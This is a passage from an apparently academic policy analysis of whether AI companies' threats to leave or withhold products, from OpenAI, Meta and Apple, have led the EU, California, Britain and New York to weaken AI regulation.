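On 24 May 2023, after an event at University College London, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told journalists that the company would try to comply with the EU's AI Act, but "if we can't, we'll cease operating" (Perrigo, 2023, *OpenAI Could Quit Europe Over New AI Rules, CEO Sam Altman Warns*). The EU was still negotiating the Act, and the wording at the time might have subjected large models such as GPT-4 to extra safety duties as "high risk" systems. Altman was not objecting to binding rules in general, since eight days earlier he had asked the US Congress to create an agency to license the most powerful AI systems.

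European politicians took OpenAI's talk of leaving Europe as a threat. Thierry Breton, the EU's industry commissioner, said there was "no point in attempting blackmail" (Malay Mail, 2023). Kim van Sparrentak, a member of the European Parliament who had worked on the AI Act, also spoke of blackmail. On 26 May, OpenAI's CEO, Sam Altman, tweeted that the company was excited to keep operating in Europe and "of course" had "no plans to leave", according to DW's *OpenAI CEO rolls back threat to quit Europe over regulation*.

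The Decoder (2023), a news site about AI, wrote that Altman had only stated the obvious, since a company that cannot obey a law has to stop selling. It also doubted that OpenAI would leave such a large market to Google. Altman's wording supports this milder reading, but he had also told Reuters that the draft would overregulate and that he had heard "it's going to get pulled back", so he was at least hoping for a weaker law. OpenAI had registered an Irish subsidiary two months before his remark, which suggests it was not planning to leave.

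The final Act put general-purpose models in their own category instead of treating them all as high risk. This was close to what OpenAI wanted, but OpenAI and others had been arguing for it before Altman spoke. His remark, which he took back two days later, seems unlikely to have made a difference.

### ChatGPT's four weeks offline in Italy

OpenAI had already taken ChatGPT offline in Italy that spring, according to Cyprus Mail (2023). It was responding to a 30 March 2023 order from Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, to stop processing Italian users' personal data. Some users' messages and payment details had been exposed to others, and the Garante doubted that OpenAI had a legal basis for training on so much personal information.

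Garante's *ChatGPT* (2023) set out the authority's terms on 12 April. By the end of the month OpenAI had to explain how it used personal data and ask users to declare that they were adults. It also had to stop citing its contract with users as the legal basis for training. And it had to let people who had never used ChatGPT object to the use of their data and have false statements about them corrected or erased.

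ChatGPT returned to Italy on 28 April, two days before the deadline. Chan (2023) reports in *ChatGPT is back in Italy after OpenAI met regulators' privacy demands* that OpenAI gave the new objection form to users across the EU, so one country's order changed the product in 26 others. The regulator seems to have given up little in return, despite some political pressure to be accommodating. The Hill's *OpenAI* notes that Matteo Salvini, a government minister, welcomed ChatGPT's return and promised that his party would help start-ups.

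OpenAI later had more success in court. In November 2024 the Garante fined it €15 million, partly for not running a public information campaign that the authority had ordered. A Rome court annulled the fine in March 2026 without deciding whether OpenAI had broken the law. Under the GDPR, a company with a main establishment in one EU country answers mainly to that country's regulator for cross-border data use. Ireland's regulator had recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary as its single establishment in February 2024, according to PPC Land, a marketing news site. The court held that the Garante should have handed the case to the Irish regulator at that point, as other countries' regulators did.

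OpenAI escaped a penalty without moving its engineers or withdrawing its product. Its Irish subsidiary changed which regulator enforced the GDPR, though the company still had to comply with the law. There is no good evidence that OpenAI chose Dublin to avoid the Garante. It registered the subsidiary six days before the Italian order, and American technology companies had been setting up in Dublin for years, largely because of tax.

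In *Establish, Then Escape?* (2026), the legal scholars Theodore Christakis and Giulio Monga find the court's reasoning on jurisdiction unpersuasive. They warn that nobody may now be able to punish OpenAI for what it did before it had an Irish establishment. A single judge made the ruling at first instance, and a higher court could still disagree. A company could not avoid the AI Act's duties on general-purpose models in the same way, because the European Commission enforces those itself.

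### What Meta and Apple kept out of Europe

In July 2024 Meta said it would release a version of its Llama model that could handle images, audio and video, but not in the EU. It blamed "the unpredictable nature of the European regulatory environment", according to Axios' *Scoop* (2024). Meta's complaint was about the GDPR, not the AI Act. It wanted to train on public posts by European users of Facebook and Instagram, and had sent more than 2 billion notifications telling them how to opt out. In June regulators told it to pause, and a couple of weeks later they sent it dozens of questions.

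Meta still planned to release the model in Britain, which has nearly the same data protection law, so it objected mainly to how EU regulators applied the law and how long they took. Only companies outside the EU could use the model, which they could download under an open licence. The Decoder reported that Meta's AI assistant would also not launch in Europe at first.

Meta got some of what it wanted. In December 2024, European data protection authorities published an opinion saying that companies could, under certain conditions, train on personal data without asking for consent. Meta launched a text-only assistant in the EU in March 2025 and began training on European posts that May. But the Irish regulator had requested the opinion, and every AI developer needed an answer to the same question. Withholding the models may have made the regulators act faster, though nobody has shown that it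 did. Meta still barred companies based in the EU from using its next generation of multimodal models, released in April 2025.

Apple's disputes concern the Digital Markets Act, an EU competition law that requires the largest platforms to open their systems to rivals. In June 2024 Apple said the law would keep Apple Intelligence, its set of AI features, off European iPhones that year. The features arrived in spring 2025, about five months after their American release. The same update added support for French, German, Italian and Spanish, so many Europeans would have had to wait anyway.

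In June 2026, Apple again delayed a release in the EU, that of Siri AI, a new version of its voice assistant. In *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU for iOS 27*, Apple complained that regulators had rejected every proposal it made for releasing the assistant while safely supporting rival ones. Brussels blamed Apple, according to ABC News' *Apple and Brussels blame each other for delaying European Union rollout* (2026). Stan (2026) notes in *For the second time, Apple Intelligence is delayed in Europe* that this time Apple gave no timeline.

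Apple did release Siri AI in Europe on its Mac computers and Vision headsets. The Digital Markets Act's duties cover the operating systems of the iPhone and iPad but not the Mac, which supports Apple's explanation. The pattern would also fit an attempt to put pressure on Brussels, because far more Europeans own iPhones than Macs. *Siri AI noch mindestens fünf Monate nicht in Europa* (van Genabith, 2026) reports that by October the Bloomberg journalist Mark Gurman thought a delay of about five months was the best Europeans could hope for, and that he saw an attempt to influence the Commission.

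These delays cost Meta and Apple much less than they would cost a company that mainly sells AI. Apple still sells phones in Europe without the new Siri. Meta gave Llama away and earns its money from advertising, so it lost hardly any sales by excluding Europeans. OpenAI or Anthropic would lose most of its European revenue by withholding its best model, which probably explains why the boldest withdrawals have come from companies with another main source of revenue.

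### Meta's refusal to sign the code

The dispute most closely related to frontier safety rules came in July 2025, and no company left the EU over it. The AI Act's duties on general-purpose models were about to take effect, and the Commission had just published the accompanying code of practice. On 18 July, Meta's chief global affairs officer, Joel Kaplan, announced that Meta would not sign it. He said the code created legal uncertainty and contained measures that "go far beyond the scope of the AI Act" (Kroet, 2025, *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice*).

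Kaplan also warned that the code would throttle the development and deployment of frontier models in Europe. He at most hinted that products might not be released there, and did not say that Meta would leave. Although Meta refused to sign the code, it is still bound by the Act. It has to prove its compliance in some other way, and can expect more inspections than companies that signed.

The Decoder's *Meta refuses to sign EU's AI Code of Practice, citing legal uncertainty* reports that OpenAI, unlike Meta, had said it would sign and saw the code as a workable way to meet the rules and grow in Europe. Google, Anthropic and Microsoft also signed, while xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. With its main competitors staying, Meta could not credibly suggest that the code would leave Europe without frontier models. The Commission had also just rejected a request from Mistral and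 other European companies to delay the Act by two years.

### OpenAI and California

In California the reported threat was to move the company itself. OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit, registered in Delaware and based in San Francisco, and later added a for-profit arm to raise money. By 2025 it wanted to restructure around a new for-profit company, and about $19 billion of funding depended on the change. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, could try to stop it because he supervises charities that operate in the state. A coalition of foundations, nonprofits and unions wanted him to. In May OpenAI made a partial concession by agreeing that the nonprofit would keep control.

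On 8 September 2025, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's executives had discussed leaving California. SFist (2025), a San Francisco news site, notes that the sources were unnamed and that leaving was a "last-ditch" option to save the company's restructuring. *Sam Altman's OpenAI Weighs California Exit Amid State's Scrutiny Of For-Profit Plan* (Malik) adds that the executives were increasingly worried about political scrutiny in the state.

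After the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI executives had discussed leaving California, the company said it was "proud to be a California-based company" and had no plans to leave, according to Hoodline's *OpenAI Denies WSJ Claim Executives Weighed California Exit Amid Regulatory Heat* (2025). The Decoder's *OpenAI leaders have discussed leaving California, according to the Wall Street Journal* quotes the denial as "no concrete plans". Neither version contradicts the Journal's report, because executives can discuss a move without planning one.

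Moving would have been expensive and might not have worked, so in the relocation formula M was high and c was low. OpenAI had taken on about 800,000 square feet of office space in one San Francisco neighbourhood, and its researchers could easily have found other jobs nearby. The attorney general's powers also extend to nonprofits from other states that do business or hold assets in California. OpenAI was already one of these because it was incorporated in Delaware, so moving its head office to Texas would not have freed it from his supervision while it still had assets or business in California.

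The company had also been making the argument more gently. For months, it had presented itself as the heart of California's economy, subtly hinting at the jobs and capital the state could lose, according to Asianet Newsable's summary of the Journal's reporting. San Francisco's mayor, Daniel Lurie, called Bonta to stress that OpenAI was in his city. Yet about two weeks before the deal, Altman told Bonta that OpenAI would neither leave nor sue if he blocked the plan. Bonta had been ready to file his own lawsuit.

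OpenAI and the California Attorney General (2025) settled instead, agreeing a memorandum on 27 October. In it, the company promises to keep the nonprofit's headquarters in California and to have the for-profit's there too. But this promise is "subject to" the nonprofit board's ability to advance its mission and to both boards' legal duties under Delaware law. The nonprofit must give the attorney general at least 21 days' written notice before it consents to moving either headquarters out of the state, which gives him some time to respond but no explicit veto. The memorandum also mentions more hiring and more offices but sets no numbers.

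The safety terms are more definite:

- On safety and security, the for-profit's directors may consider only the mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. They may not consider shareholders' profits.
- A safety committee of the nonprofit's board can require changes or halt the release of a model, even one that OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow.
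- The committee's chair may not sit on the for-profit's board, but can attend its meetings and see its papers.
- OpenAI must tell the attorney general in advance about any material change to the committee's authority, and its senior staff must be available to meet his office every quarter.

In return, Bonta agreed not to object to the restructuring. It is unclear whether the prospect of losing OpenAI made him more lenient, but critics thought he had settled for too little. CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025) reports that a coalition of more than 60 nonprofits had wanted OpenAI to transfer its assets to an independent charity, as a Californian health insurer did in the 1990s. The coalition objected that the same people could sit on both the nonprofit and for-profit boards. One member saw "a bazillion conflicts of interest", and another thought the deal showed a corporation's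 tremendous influence. Steven Adler, who once led a product safety team at OpenAI, wanted the safety committee to be more independent.

Delaware offers a partial comparison because it had no OpenAI headquarters to lose. Its attorney general, Kathy Jennings, obtained nearly identical safety terms, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). If Bonta had accepted weaker safety terms to protect jobs, we might expect Delaware's terms to be stricter. However, the two offices worked together, so Jennings's terms may reflect what Bonta would accept. Delaware also had a reason to be careful about demanding strict terms, because companies had been threatening to register elsewhere.

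Bonta treated OpenAI's presence in California as worth bargaining for. MLex's *California AG won't oppose OpenAI's recapitalization* (2025) summarises his official statement, in which he listed OpenAI's remaining in the state among the concessions he had secured, alongside safety and the proper use of charitable assets. If Altman meant what he had said two weeks earlier, OpenAI already intended to stay. The threat to leave may therefore have benefited the company even after it was withdrawn.

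This case is also weak evidence of how a state would fare with a safety statute. Bonta had unusual leverage because OpenAI had started as a charity and needed him not to object to its restructuring. He would not have that leverage over Google or Anthropic, which did not start as charities.

### When Meta carried out its threat

Canada's Online News Act, passed in June 2023, requires the largest platforms to pay news publishers whose work appears on them. Meta had warned for months that it would remove news instead, and it began doing so on 1 August. Canadians could no longer see or share news from any outlet, Canadian or foreign, on Facebook or Instagram. The government stopped advertising on both platforms but kept the law, and Meta was still blocking news two years later.

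The threat was credible because Meta had little to lose by carrying it out. The government estimated that the law would cost the company about C$62 million a year, and Meta said that news made up less than 3% of what people saw in their Facebook feeds. Canadians seemed to keep using Facebook about as much as before, according to early data. Publishers lost much more. A year later, the Media Ecosystem Observatory, a Canadian research group, found that news outlets had lost 85% of their engagement on Facebook and Instagram.

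Meta also had a reason to accept some loss, because other governments were considering similar laws and would notice if it paid. It had blocked news in Australia in February 2021 and restored it about a week later, after the government agreed to amend its law. The Canadian government therefore had little reason to think Meta was bluffing.

Google also threatened to remove news links from its Canadian search results, but doing so would have made its search engine worse. In November 2023 it agreed to pay C$100 million a year, well below the government's estimate of C$172 million. Google probably gained more from its threat than Meta, which carried its threat out, because Google kept its search results intact and still cut the cost of the rule by about two fifths.

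None of this involved moving a company. Meta kept its offices in Canada and continued to sell ads there. The nearest equivalent for a frontier developer would be dropping one feature that a rule made expensive, such as generating images of real people.

### What the public record misses

At least some owners do carry out threats to move. In July 2024 Elon Musk announced that SpaceX and the social network X would move their headquarters from California to Texas, and both did. He called a new state law about schools and pupils' gender identity the final straw. His AI company, xAI, stayed in the Bay Area, near the researchers it wanted to hire.

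AI companies withdraw products more often than they relocate. The record is incomplete, but this conclusion is fairly safe because the press would notice if a frontier developer moved its headquarters. The missing evidence matters more for smaller decisions, such as where to put the next data centre or research team, because a developer might never explain them.

The public record is a poor guide to whether threats work. Suppose companies make ten credible threats in private, and ministers drop the rules in response, while another ten threats are public bluffs that ministers ignore. A newspaper reader would count ten threats and no successes, although half of the twenty had worked. OpenAI's discussions about leaving California became public only because somebody told a reporter. Even when companies warn openly, as they did over SB 1047, the California safety bill that the governor vetoed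 in 2024, it can be hard to tell how much the warnings mattered.

Companies can also blame a regulator for delays that would have happened anyway, as Apple could have while it was still translating its features. Attributing every delayed feature to regulation would therefore exaggerate how often rules keep products off the market.

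## Have governments weakened AI rules for fear of losing investment?

Politicians rarely announce that they dropped a rule to keep a company from leaving, but there may be other evidence that they did. An official might mention lost investment, in public or to a reporter. The government might change the rule soon after a company warned that it would leave. The change would probably also favour companies that could move, since a government gains little by weakening a rule to keep a company that can't leave.

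All of these signs can mislead. Protecting investment sounds better than pleasing a donor, so officials may cite it when it isn't the real reason. Companies usually issue their warnings just before a vote, when legislators are often changing the bill for other reasons. If a government weakens a rule before anyone has threatened it, there is no timing to check. The table applies the test to five decisions.

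| Decision | Did officials cite lost investment? | Did it follow an exit threat? | Did it favour companies that could move? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California vetoed SB 1047, 2024 | The governor worried aloud about losing the state's lead, but not in his veto message | It came 39 days after OpenAI warned that talent would leave | Partly, but moving would not have freed them from the bill |
| California signed SB 53, 2025 | No, the governor said the industry would keep thriving | It came three weeks after a report that OpenAI had discussed leaving over something else | No, large developers got new duties |
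| The EU delayed parts of the AI Act, 2026 | They cited competitiveness | No known threat to leave, though Meta warned that Europe could miss out on services | No, the duties on frontier models stayed |
| Britain postponed its AI bill, 2025 | Yes, according to an unnamed Labour source | No known public threat | Yes, the bill was for the largest developers |
| New York softened the RAISE Act, 2025 | No | Critics warned that companies might withhold models | Partly, but moving would not have freed them from the bill |

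### California's veto

State senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The bill would have required developers of the largest models to take precautions against catastrophes, such as a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. A developer that skipped the precautions would have been liable if its model then caused major harm. The state Senate passed the bill 32 to 1 in May.

Opposition grew over the summer. On 6 August NVCA (2024), the American venture capital trade association, wrote that the bill could harm California's economy, and pointed to more than 4,200 AI start-ups in the state that had raised money since 2020. Hardly any of them would have had to comply, because the bill mainly concerned models that cost over $100 million to train. According to Bustamante, writing for the European Audiovisual Observatory, Wiener amended the bill substantially on 15 August on industry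 advice, dropping a proposed state division for frontier models and a penalty for perjury.

Six days later, OpenAI (2024) gave the best-known warning, writing to Wiener that the bill would "lead California's world-class engineers and entrepreneurs to leave the state". OpenAI did not say that it would leave. It also quoted Zoe Lofgren, a Democratic member of Congress from Silicon Valley, who saw a real risk that companies would incorporate elsewhere or not release their models in California.

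Incorporating outside California would not have exempted a developer from the bill, which would have applied to OpenAI even though it was already a Delaware company. Wiener replied that the talk of leaving made no sense, because the bill covered any developer doing business in California (PYMNTS's *California Senator Responds to OpenAI Opposition to AI Bill*). In the relocation formula given earlier, c was close to zero. A developer could have avoided the bill by withholding its models from Californians, but it would have lost its sales in the most populous state.

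In most of its letter, OpenAI argued that Congress, rather than the states, should regulate frontier models. It said that catastrophic risks were a national security matter, that states would compete with federal agencies for scarce experts, and that a single set of rules would help the country stay ahead of China. A company planning to escape safety rules by moving to Texas would have little reason to ask for federal ones. But OpenAI may have expected Congress to take years, in which case it could oppose a state bill by asking for federal rules without facing them soon.

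Governor Gavin Newsom seems to have taken the economic warnings seriously. On 17 September he told a technology conference, "We dominate this space, and I don't want to lose that." According to Bloomberg's *Newsom Says He's Concerned About 'Chilling Effect' of AI Bill* (2024), he added that signing the wrong bills over a few years could profoundly affect the state's competitiveness. He vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September.

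Newsom (2024) gave other reasons in his veto message. He objected that the bill regulated only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public a false sense of security when smaller ones might prove just as dangerous, and that it did so whether or not a model was used in a high-risk setting. He wanted rules based on evidence about how AI systems were developing, and said he had signed more than a dozen other AI bills in the previous 30 days. He began the message by noting that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, but did not mention that any of them might leave.

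These reasons look less convincing because SB 53, which Newsom signed a year later, also applies only to models trained with enormous computing power, regardless of where people use them. If those features had been decisive in 2024, he should have vetoed SB 53 too. The biggest difference between the bills was how much they required of developers. SB 53 mostly requires them to publish and report what they do, and the law firm Wilson Sonsini calls it a "pared-back successor" to SB 1047. That suggests Newsom vetoed SB 1047 at least partly because of its burden on the industry, although he may also have learned from the expert report he commissioned in between.

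Lobbying is the obvious alternative explanation. The Los Angeles Times' *Careful not to stifle innovation, Newsom hesitates on major tech bills* (2024) reports that Facebook and Google together spent nearly $800,000 in the first half of 2024 lobbying the state on SB 1047 and dozens of other matters. More than half a dozen technology executives and investors had each given over $100,000 to help Newsom survive a recall election. Newsom made his remarks about dominance on stage with Marc Benioff, the head of Salesforce and godfather of Newsom's oldest child. Nancy Pelosi and other Democrats in Congress also opposed SB 1047.

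But lobbying and fear of losing companies are hard to separate, because companies can use lobbyists to spread the fear. An industry lobbyist quoted in the same article said Newsom was mindful that a healthy technology sector was critical to paying for the state's social safety net. In the game between a government and a citizen described earlier, this is an argument about L, the government's dependence on the company. To tell the two explanations apart, we would need to know what Newsom would have done if the companies had been unable to move. He might still have vetoed the bill, because California could also lose its lead if its companies stayed but slowed down.

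Fear of losing the industry probably contributed to the veto. The governor said as much 12 days earlier, and his official reasons don't fully explain what he did next. But nothing shows that he would have signed the bill without that fear.

### A year later

Newsom signed SB 53 exactly a year after the veto. The California Governor's Office's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California's world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025) again said that California had 32 of the top 50 AI companies, this time alongside Newsom's claim that the state could regulate while the industry continued to thrive. It added that Bay Area companies had received more than half of the world's venture funding for AI start-ups in 2024, and that California had 15.7% of American AI job postings, compared with 8.8% in Texas. A governor can see such a lead as a reason to worry about losing companies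 or as a reason to expect them to stay.

Newsom (2025) explained his signature in *Governor Newsom's SB-53 Signing Message*, emphasising the expert report and the lack of national AI safety standards. He encouraged the legislature to align the law with any federal standards Washington adopted, without lowering the level of protection.

The timing is also evidence against the straitjacket. Newsom signed the bill three weeks after the report that OpenAI executives had discussed leaving California over the company's restructuring. He evidently did not think that a duty to publish safety plans would push OpenAI out. The U.S. House of Representatives had also passed a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws, which the Senate removed that summer by 99 votes to 1. Fear of losing companies may have limited what SB 53 required of them, but it did not stop California from passing the law.

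### The EU's digital omnibus

On 19 November 2025 the European Commission proposed a "digital omnibus", a package of amendments to the EU's digital laws that would delay parts of the AI Act. According to Reuters' *EU to delay 'high risk' AI rules until 2027* (2025), the Commission was trying to cut red tape, head off criticism from large technology companies and make Europe more competitive. The European Parliament approved the AI part in June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*. The AI part took effect on 27 July.

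The main change delayed the rules for "high-risk" systems, which were due to apply from August 2026. They now start in December 2027 for uses such as hiring, education and policing, and in August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* lists several smaller concessions. For example, the amendments narrow the definition of a safety component, so fewer systems count as high-risk, and give medium-sized companies some of the relief that small ones already had. Companies must now support their staff in learning about AI, but no longer have to ensure that staff know enough.

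Frontier developers gained little from this. Their duties to test and document general-purpose models had applied since August 2025, and *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a guide to the changes, notes that the EU rolled back nothing already in force. The EU also banned AI systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent. The Commission's AI Office gained more power over products that developers build on their own models. If the EU had feared that frontier developers would leave, we would expect it to have relaxed their duties first.

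The official explanation for the delay is fairly convincing. According to the preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), technical standards, which tell companies how to comply, were late, and member states were slow to set up the necessary authorities. Without the standards, a maker of medical software would have had to meet legal requirements before knowing what would satisfy them. But late standards don't explain why the EU also weakened the duty to train staff, for which the preamble cites the burden on smaller companies.

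The preamble also mentions competitiveness, and the Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence* presents the law as a step towards a more competitive Europe. It traces the effort to 2024, when EU leaders responded to reports by two former Italian prime ministers, Mario Draghi and Enrico Letta. Draghi was worried about literal capital flight. His report said nearly 30% of the European start-ups that reached a value of $1 billion between 2008 and 2021 had moved their headquarters abroad, mostly to the United States. He blamed inconsistent and restrictive regulation, but also the difficulty of raising money and expanding across Europe.

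Fear of losing companies influenced the EU's general policy, but its effect on the AI amendments is much harder to identify. The amendments are part of a wider campaign in which the Commission has put forward ten omnibus packages, on subjects including chemicals, defence and farming, and farms can hardly move abroad. The campaign seems to be a response to slow growth and complaints about paperwork, which would exist even if no company could leave.

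American pressure is a stronger rival explanation. The Irish Times' *EU set to water down landmark AI Act* (2025), a Financial Times report published 11 days before the proposal, cites a senior EU official as saying that the EU had been discussing changes to the act with the Trump administration. EU officials were wary of provoking the White House, and had earlier feared that it might cut off weapons or intelligence for Ukraine or start a trade war.

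The pressure became more explicit five days after the proposal, when Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, went to Brussels. He offered a "cool steel and aluminum deal" if the EU rolled back its technology rules, according to Bloomberg's *Lutnick Says EU Must Ease Tech Rules for Lower Steel Tariffs* (2025). The United States was charging a 50% tariff on both metals. Euronews (2025) reports that he wanted the rules applied in a more balanced way and did not ask the EU to abolish them. The US Commerce Department's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Lutnick meets with EU Leaders in Brussels* also describes a balanced approach as the condition for lower tariffs.

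Teresa Ribera, a vice-president of the Commission, replied that the digital rulebook was "not up for negotiation", according to Bloomberg's *EU Rejects US Demand to Ease Tech Rules for Lower Steel Tariffs* (2025). The offer came too late to have caused the proposal, though the earlier talks might have contributed. In any case, a steel tariff is not capital flight, because it would put pressure on Brussels even if no AI company could move.

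The timing of the Commission's change of mind fits both late standards and American pressure. In July 2025 the Commission refused Mistral and other European companies a two-year delay. Four months later it proposed a delay for the high-risk rules. By then the standards had fallen further behind schedule, and the EU had a provisional trade deal with Trump to protect. But American pressure alone would not explain why the duties on frontier models survived, since most of the companies subject to them are American.

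### Britain's postponed bill

Britain's AI bill is the case that best fits the claim that governments weaken rules for fear of losing investment, though the evidence comes from unnamed sources. Before the 2024 election, Labour promised binding rules for the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models. After it won, ministers planned a short bill that would have made those companies submit their models to the government's AI institute for testing.

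The Guardian reported in February 2025 that ministers had intended to publish the bill before Christmas but had put it off. One Labour source told the paper ministers were reluctant to do anything that might make Britain less attractive to AI companies. In June the paper reported that the bill would take at least another year, because ministers now wanted a broader one that also covered copyright. By the end of 2025 they had still not published it.

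The government had a lot of investment to lose. In January 2025 it announced an AI plan along with £14 billion of promised private investment. During Trump's state visit that September, American technology companies promised another £31 billion, including £22 billion from Microsoft. Much of this was for data centres that had not yet been built, and a company can move a planned data centre elsewhere at almost no cost.

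But the bill would have given the companies little reason to build elsewhere, because a testing duty does not depend on where the computers are. Several developers had also promised already to let the institute test their models. Ministers may have worried more about annoying companies whose investment they wanted to announce than about the cost. That would still be regulatory chill, and it would fit Hirschman's view that smaller countries have more to fear from capital flight, since Britain is a much smaller market than the United States or the EU.

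The same Labour sources attributed the delay to Trump's election. Britain wanted a trade deal with the United States, and in February 2025 both countries refused to sign the declaration at the Paris AI summit. Waiting to see what the United States would do explains the timing at least as well as fear of losing investment, because the bill stalled soon after the American election and no developer is known to have threatened publicly to leave. The two motives reinforced each other, since most of the investors were American and dropping a bill to please Trump could also please companies such as Microsoft.

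### What New York gave up

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, but Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December only after its sponsors agreed to rewrite it. The original would have banned developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It set maximum fines of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The rewritten law drops the ban and cuts the maximum fines by 90%.

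Hochul said she wanted a common standard with California. This is plausible, because California's SB 53 became law after the New York legislature had passed RAISE, and much of RAISE's new text follows SB 53 closely. The rewrite did not weaken every part of the bill. Developers usually have less time to report an incident in New York than in California, and a new office will oversee them. But wanting a common standard does not explain why she gave up the ban, because New York could have kept it and added California's duties.

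Developers and their investors had been campaigning against the bill. A political fund backed by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had more than $100 million to spend on elections. In November 2025 it chose Alex Bores, the bill's sponsor in the state assembly, as its first target in his run for Congress. This pressure threatened politicians' careers and did not depend on companies being able to leave New York.

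The states also faced federal pressure. On 11 December President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and allowing the government to withhold some broadband funding from states with laws it considered onerous. A draft had leaked in November, so Hochul knew of the threat while she was negotiating. The threat may have made a milder law more attractive to her, but she still signed the bill about a week after the order.

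Capital flight probably mattered least in New York. When the legislature passed the bill, critics warned that developers might not offer their best models in the state. Bores answered that developers had no economic reason to give up such a large market. The dispute was about whether developers would withdraw products, and the leading ones already had their headquarters in other states.

### How is fear of China different?

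Fear of falling behind China can lead to the same weak rules as fear of capital flight, but it doesn't depend on developers being able to leave. Even if no company, researcher or computer chip could cross a border, a government might worry that safety tests would slow its developers down while Chinese developers caught up.

In an earlier example, a government weighed a rule worth $1 billion against the chance p of losing a company worth $10 billion. If companies couldn't leave, p would be zero, and the government should keep the rule. But if it also believed that the rule would delay its developers by one month, and that a month of its lead over China was worth $2 billion, it would drop the rule even with no risk of losing the company.

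The two fears also lead to different behaviour. A government that fears capital flight tries to keep companies happy. One that fears China might relax companies' safety duties, but it might also stop them from selling chips to Chinese customers or cut off their foreign users. The US government has done all of these things, and the restrictions cost American companies sales. Rivalry with China therefore explains American federal policy better than the straitjacket does. The United States also has less reason to fear that companies will leave, because no other country has comparable computing capacity.

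Companies often use both arguments at once. OpenAI's letter about SB 1047 warned that engineers would leave California and that the United States needed to keep its advantage over China. The first warning gives California a reason to worry about losing engineers to states like Texas, while the argument about China is a reason to oppose strict rules anywhere in the United States, although OpenAI used it to argue for federal rules.

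### Is the fear holding governments back?

In *The Tragedy of AI Governance*, an essay for Just Security, the legal scholar Simon Chesterman argues that most states are more wary of regulating AI too much than too little, because they fear driving innovation elsewhere. He thinks this is rational for small jurisdictions, which have to accept rules that others make. He also considers it significant that no major jurisdiction has banned research on general AI, either because the threat does not seem immediate or because a ban would push the research abroad.

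Chesterman describes regulatory chill well, but he infers governments' fear of losing investment mostly from the absence of rules. Governments may also have done little because they knew little about AI or had more urgent problems. The exceptions he gives fit the theory better. He says the EU and China are large or determined enough to impose tough controls, and that Beijing broke up its technology companies even though their shares lost trillions of dollars.

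The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, saw "regulatory chill" spreading in the EU in 2025. It cited the Commission's withdrawal of a proposed AI liability law and pressure to apply the AI Act as flexibly as possible without changing its text. It also argued that the fight over California's SB 1047 "opened the floodgates" for presenting regulation and innovation as opposed. Eight Democratic members of Congress had written to Newsom that they were very concerned about the bill's effect on the state's innovation economy.

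AI Now uses "chill" to mean more than fear that companies will leave. It attributes the change in Europe to right-wing election victories, a growing focus on security and pressure from Trump. The Commission said it withdrew the liability proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. These explanations overlap, but fear of Trump and fear of losing Mistral would be different reasons for the EU to give way.

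Others think governments are wrong to expect regulation to hold their countries back. In the Lawfare article *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) call it a fallacy that the United States cannot regulate AI because China won't. China has had rules for recommendation algorithms since 2021 and for generative AI since 2023. Before releasing a chatbot to the public, a Chinese company must pass a security assessment and file the model with the government. More than 700 models had been through this process by the end of 2025, while Chinese developers remained at or near the frontier.

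Graylin and Rosenwasser's evidence refutes the claim that China doesn't regulate, but it is less useful for judging how much regulation burdens developers. Much of the Chinese review concerns political content, which is different from testing whether a model could help someone build a weapon. Chinese developers might also have advanced faster without the review. Graylin and Rosenwasser also argue that China is not racing at full speed, because Beijing discouraged its companies from buying Nvidia's H200 chips, which were better than Chinese ones. But Beijing wanted to create demand for Chinese chips, which could be a way to compete over the longer term.

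They also concede that heavy-handed rules can slow a field down and protect established companies. They see Europe's shortage of frontier developers, which limited venture capital has made worse, as a warning about overregulation. Their argument still supports pre-release review of the kind China already has, which is stricter than anything current American law requires.

### Developers who asked for rules

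In 2026 some of the largest American developers asked for more rules, and the federal government resisted. This doesn't fit the straitjacket argument, which assumes that companies want fewer rules and that governments give way.

In a June essay, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for binding tests of models before release, like those for new drugs, and for a government power to block unsafe ones. Graylin and Rosenwasser describe this as a reversal of Anthropic's position. Later that month, after the Commerce Department had cut off foreign access to Anthropic's models and managed the launch of one of OpenAI's, executives told Politico that this improvised approach was more damaging than anything the Biden administration had proposed. The industry now wanted a formal framework, although Constantin (2026), in *Silicon Valley paid to kill AI regulation*, notes that it had donated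 heavily to Trump after he promised to leave AI alone.

In September, after several employees of AI companies publicly warned of catastrophe, Altman said OpenAI favoured coordinating an industry-wide slowdown. *Push for AI regulation mounts* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Altman would have no problem telling investors that OpenAI had put safety first at a financial cost. Amodei also wanted frontier developers in democratic countries to slow down together, and said they might need an exemption from competition law to do so. President Trump rejected the idea of a slowdown.

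The developers who wish to coordinate are in a similar position to the towns in the tax models described earlier, each of which would accept a higher tax if the others raised theirs too. A developer that slows down alone loses customers to its competitors, but it loses far fewer if they slow down too. A company might therefore lobby against a state law that it thinks burdens it more than its competitors and still welcome a rule that binds everyone.

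Self-interest may explain some of these requests for regulation. Chesterman suggests that large companies want friendly regulation partly because it raises their competitors' costs. Companies could also benefit if federal rules replaced stricter state ones. AI Now points out that Altman told Congress in 2023 that regulation was essential, but fifteen months later his company was lobbying against a safety bill. We should therefore give more weight to support for a particular bill than to general calls for regulation.

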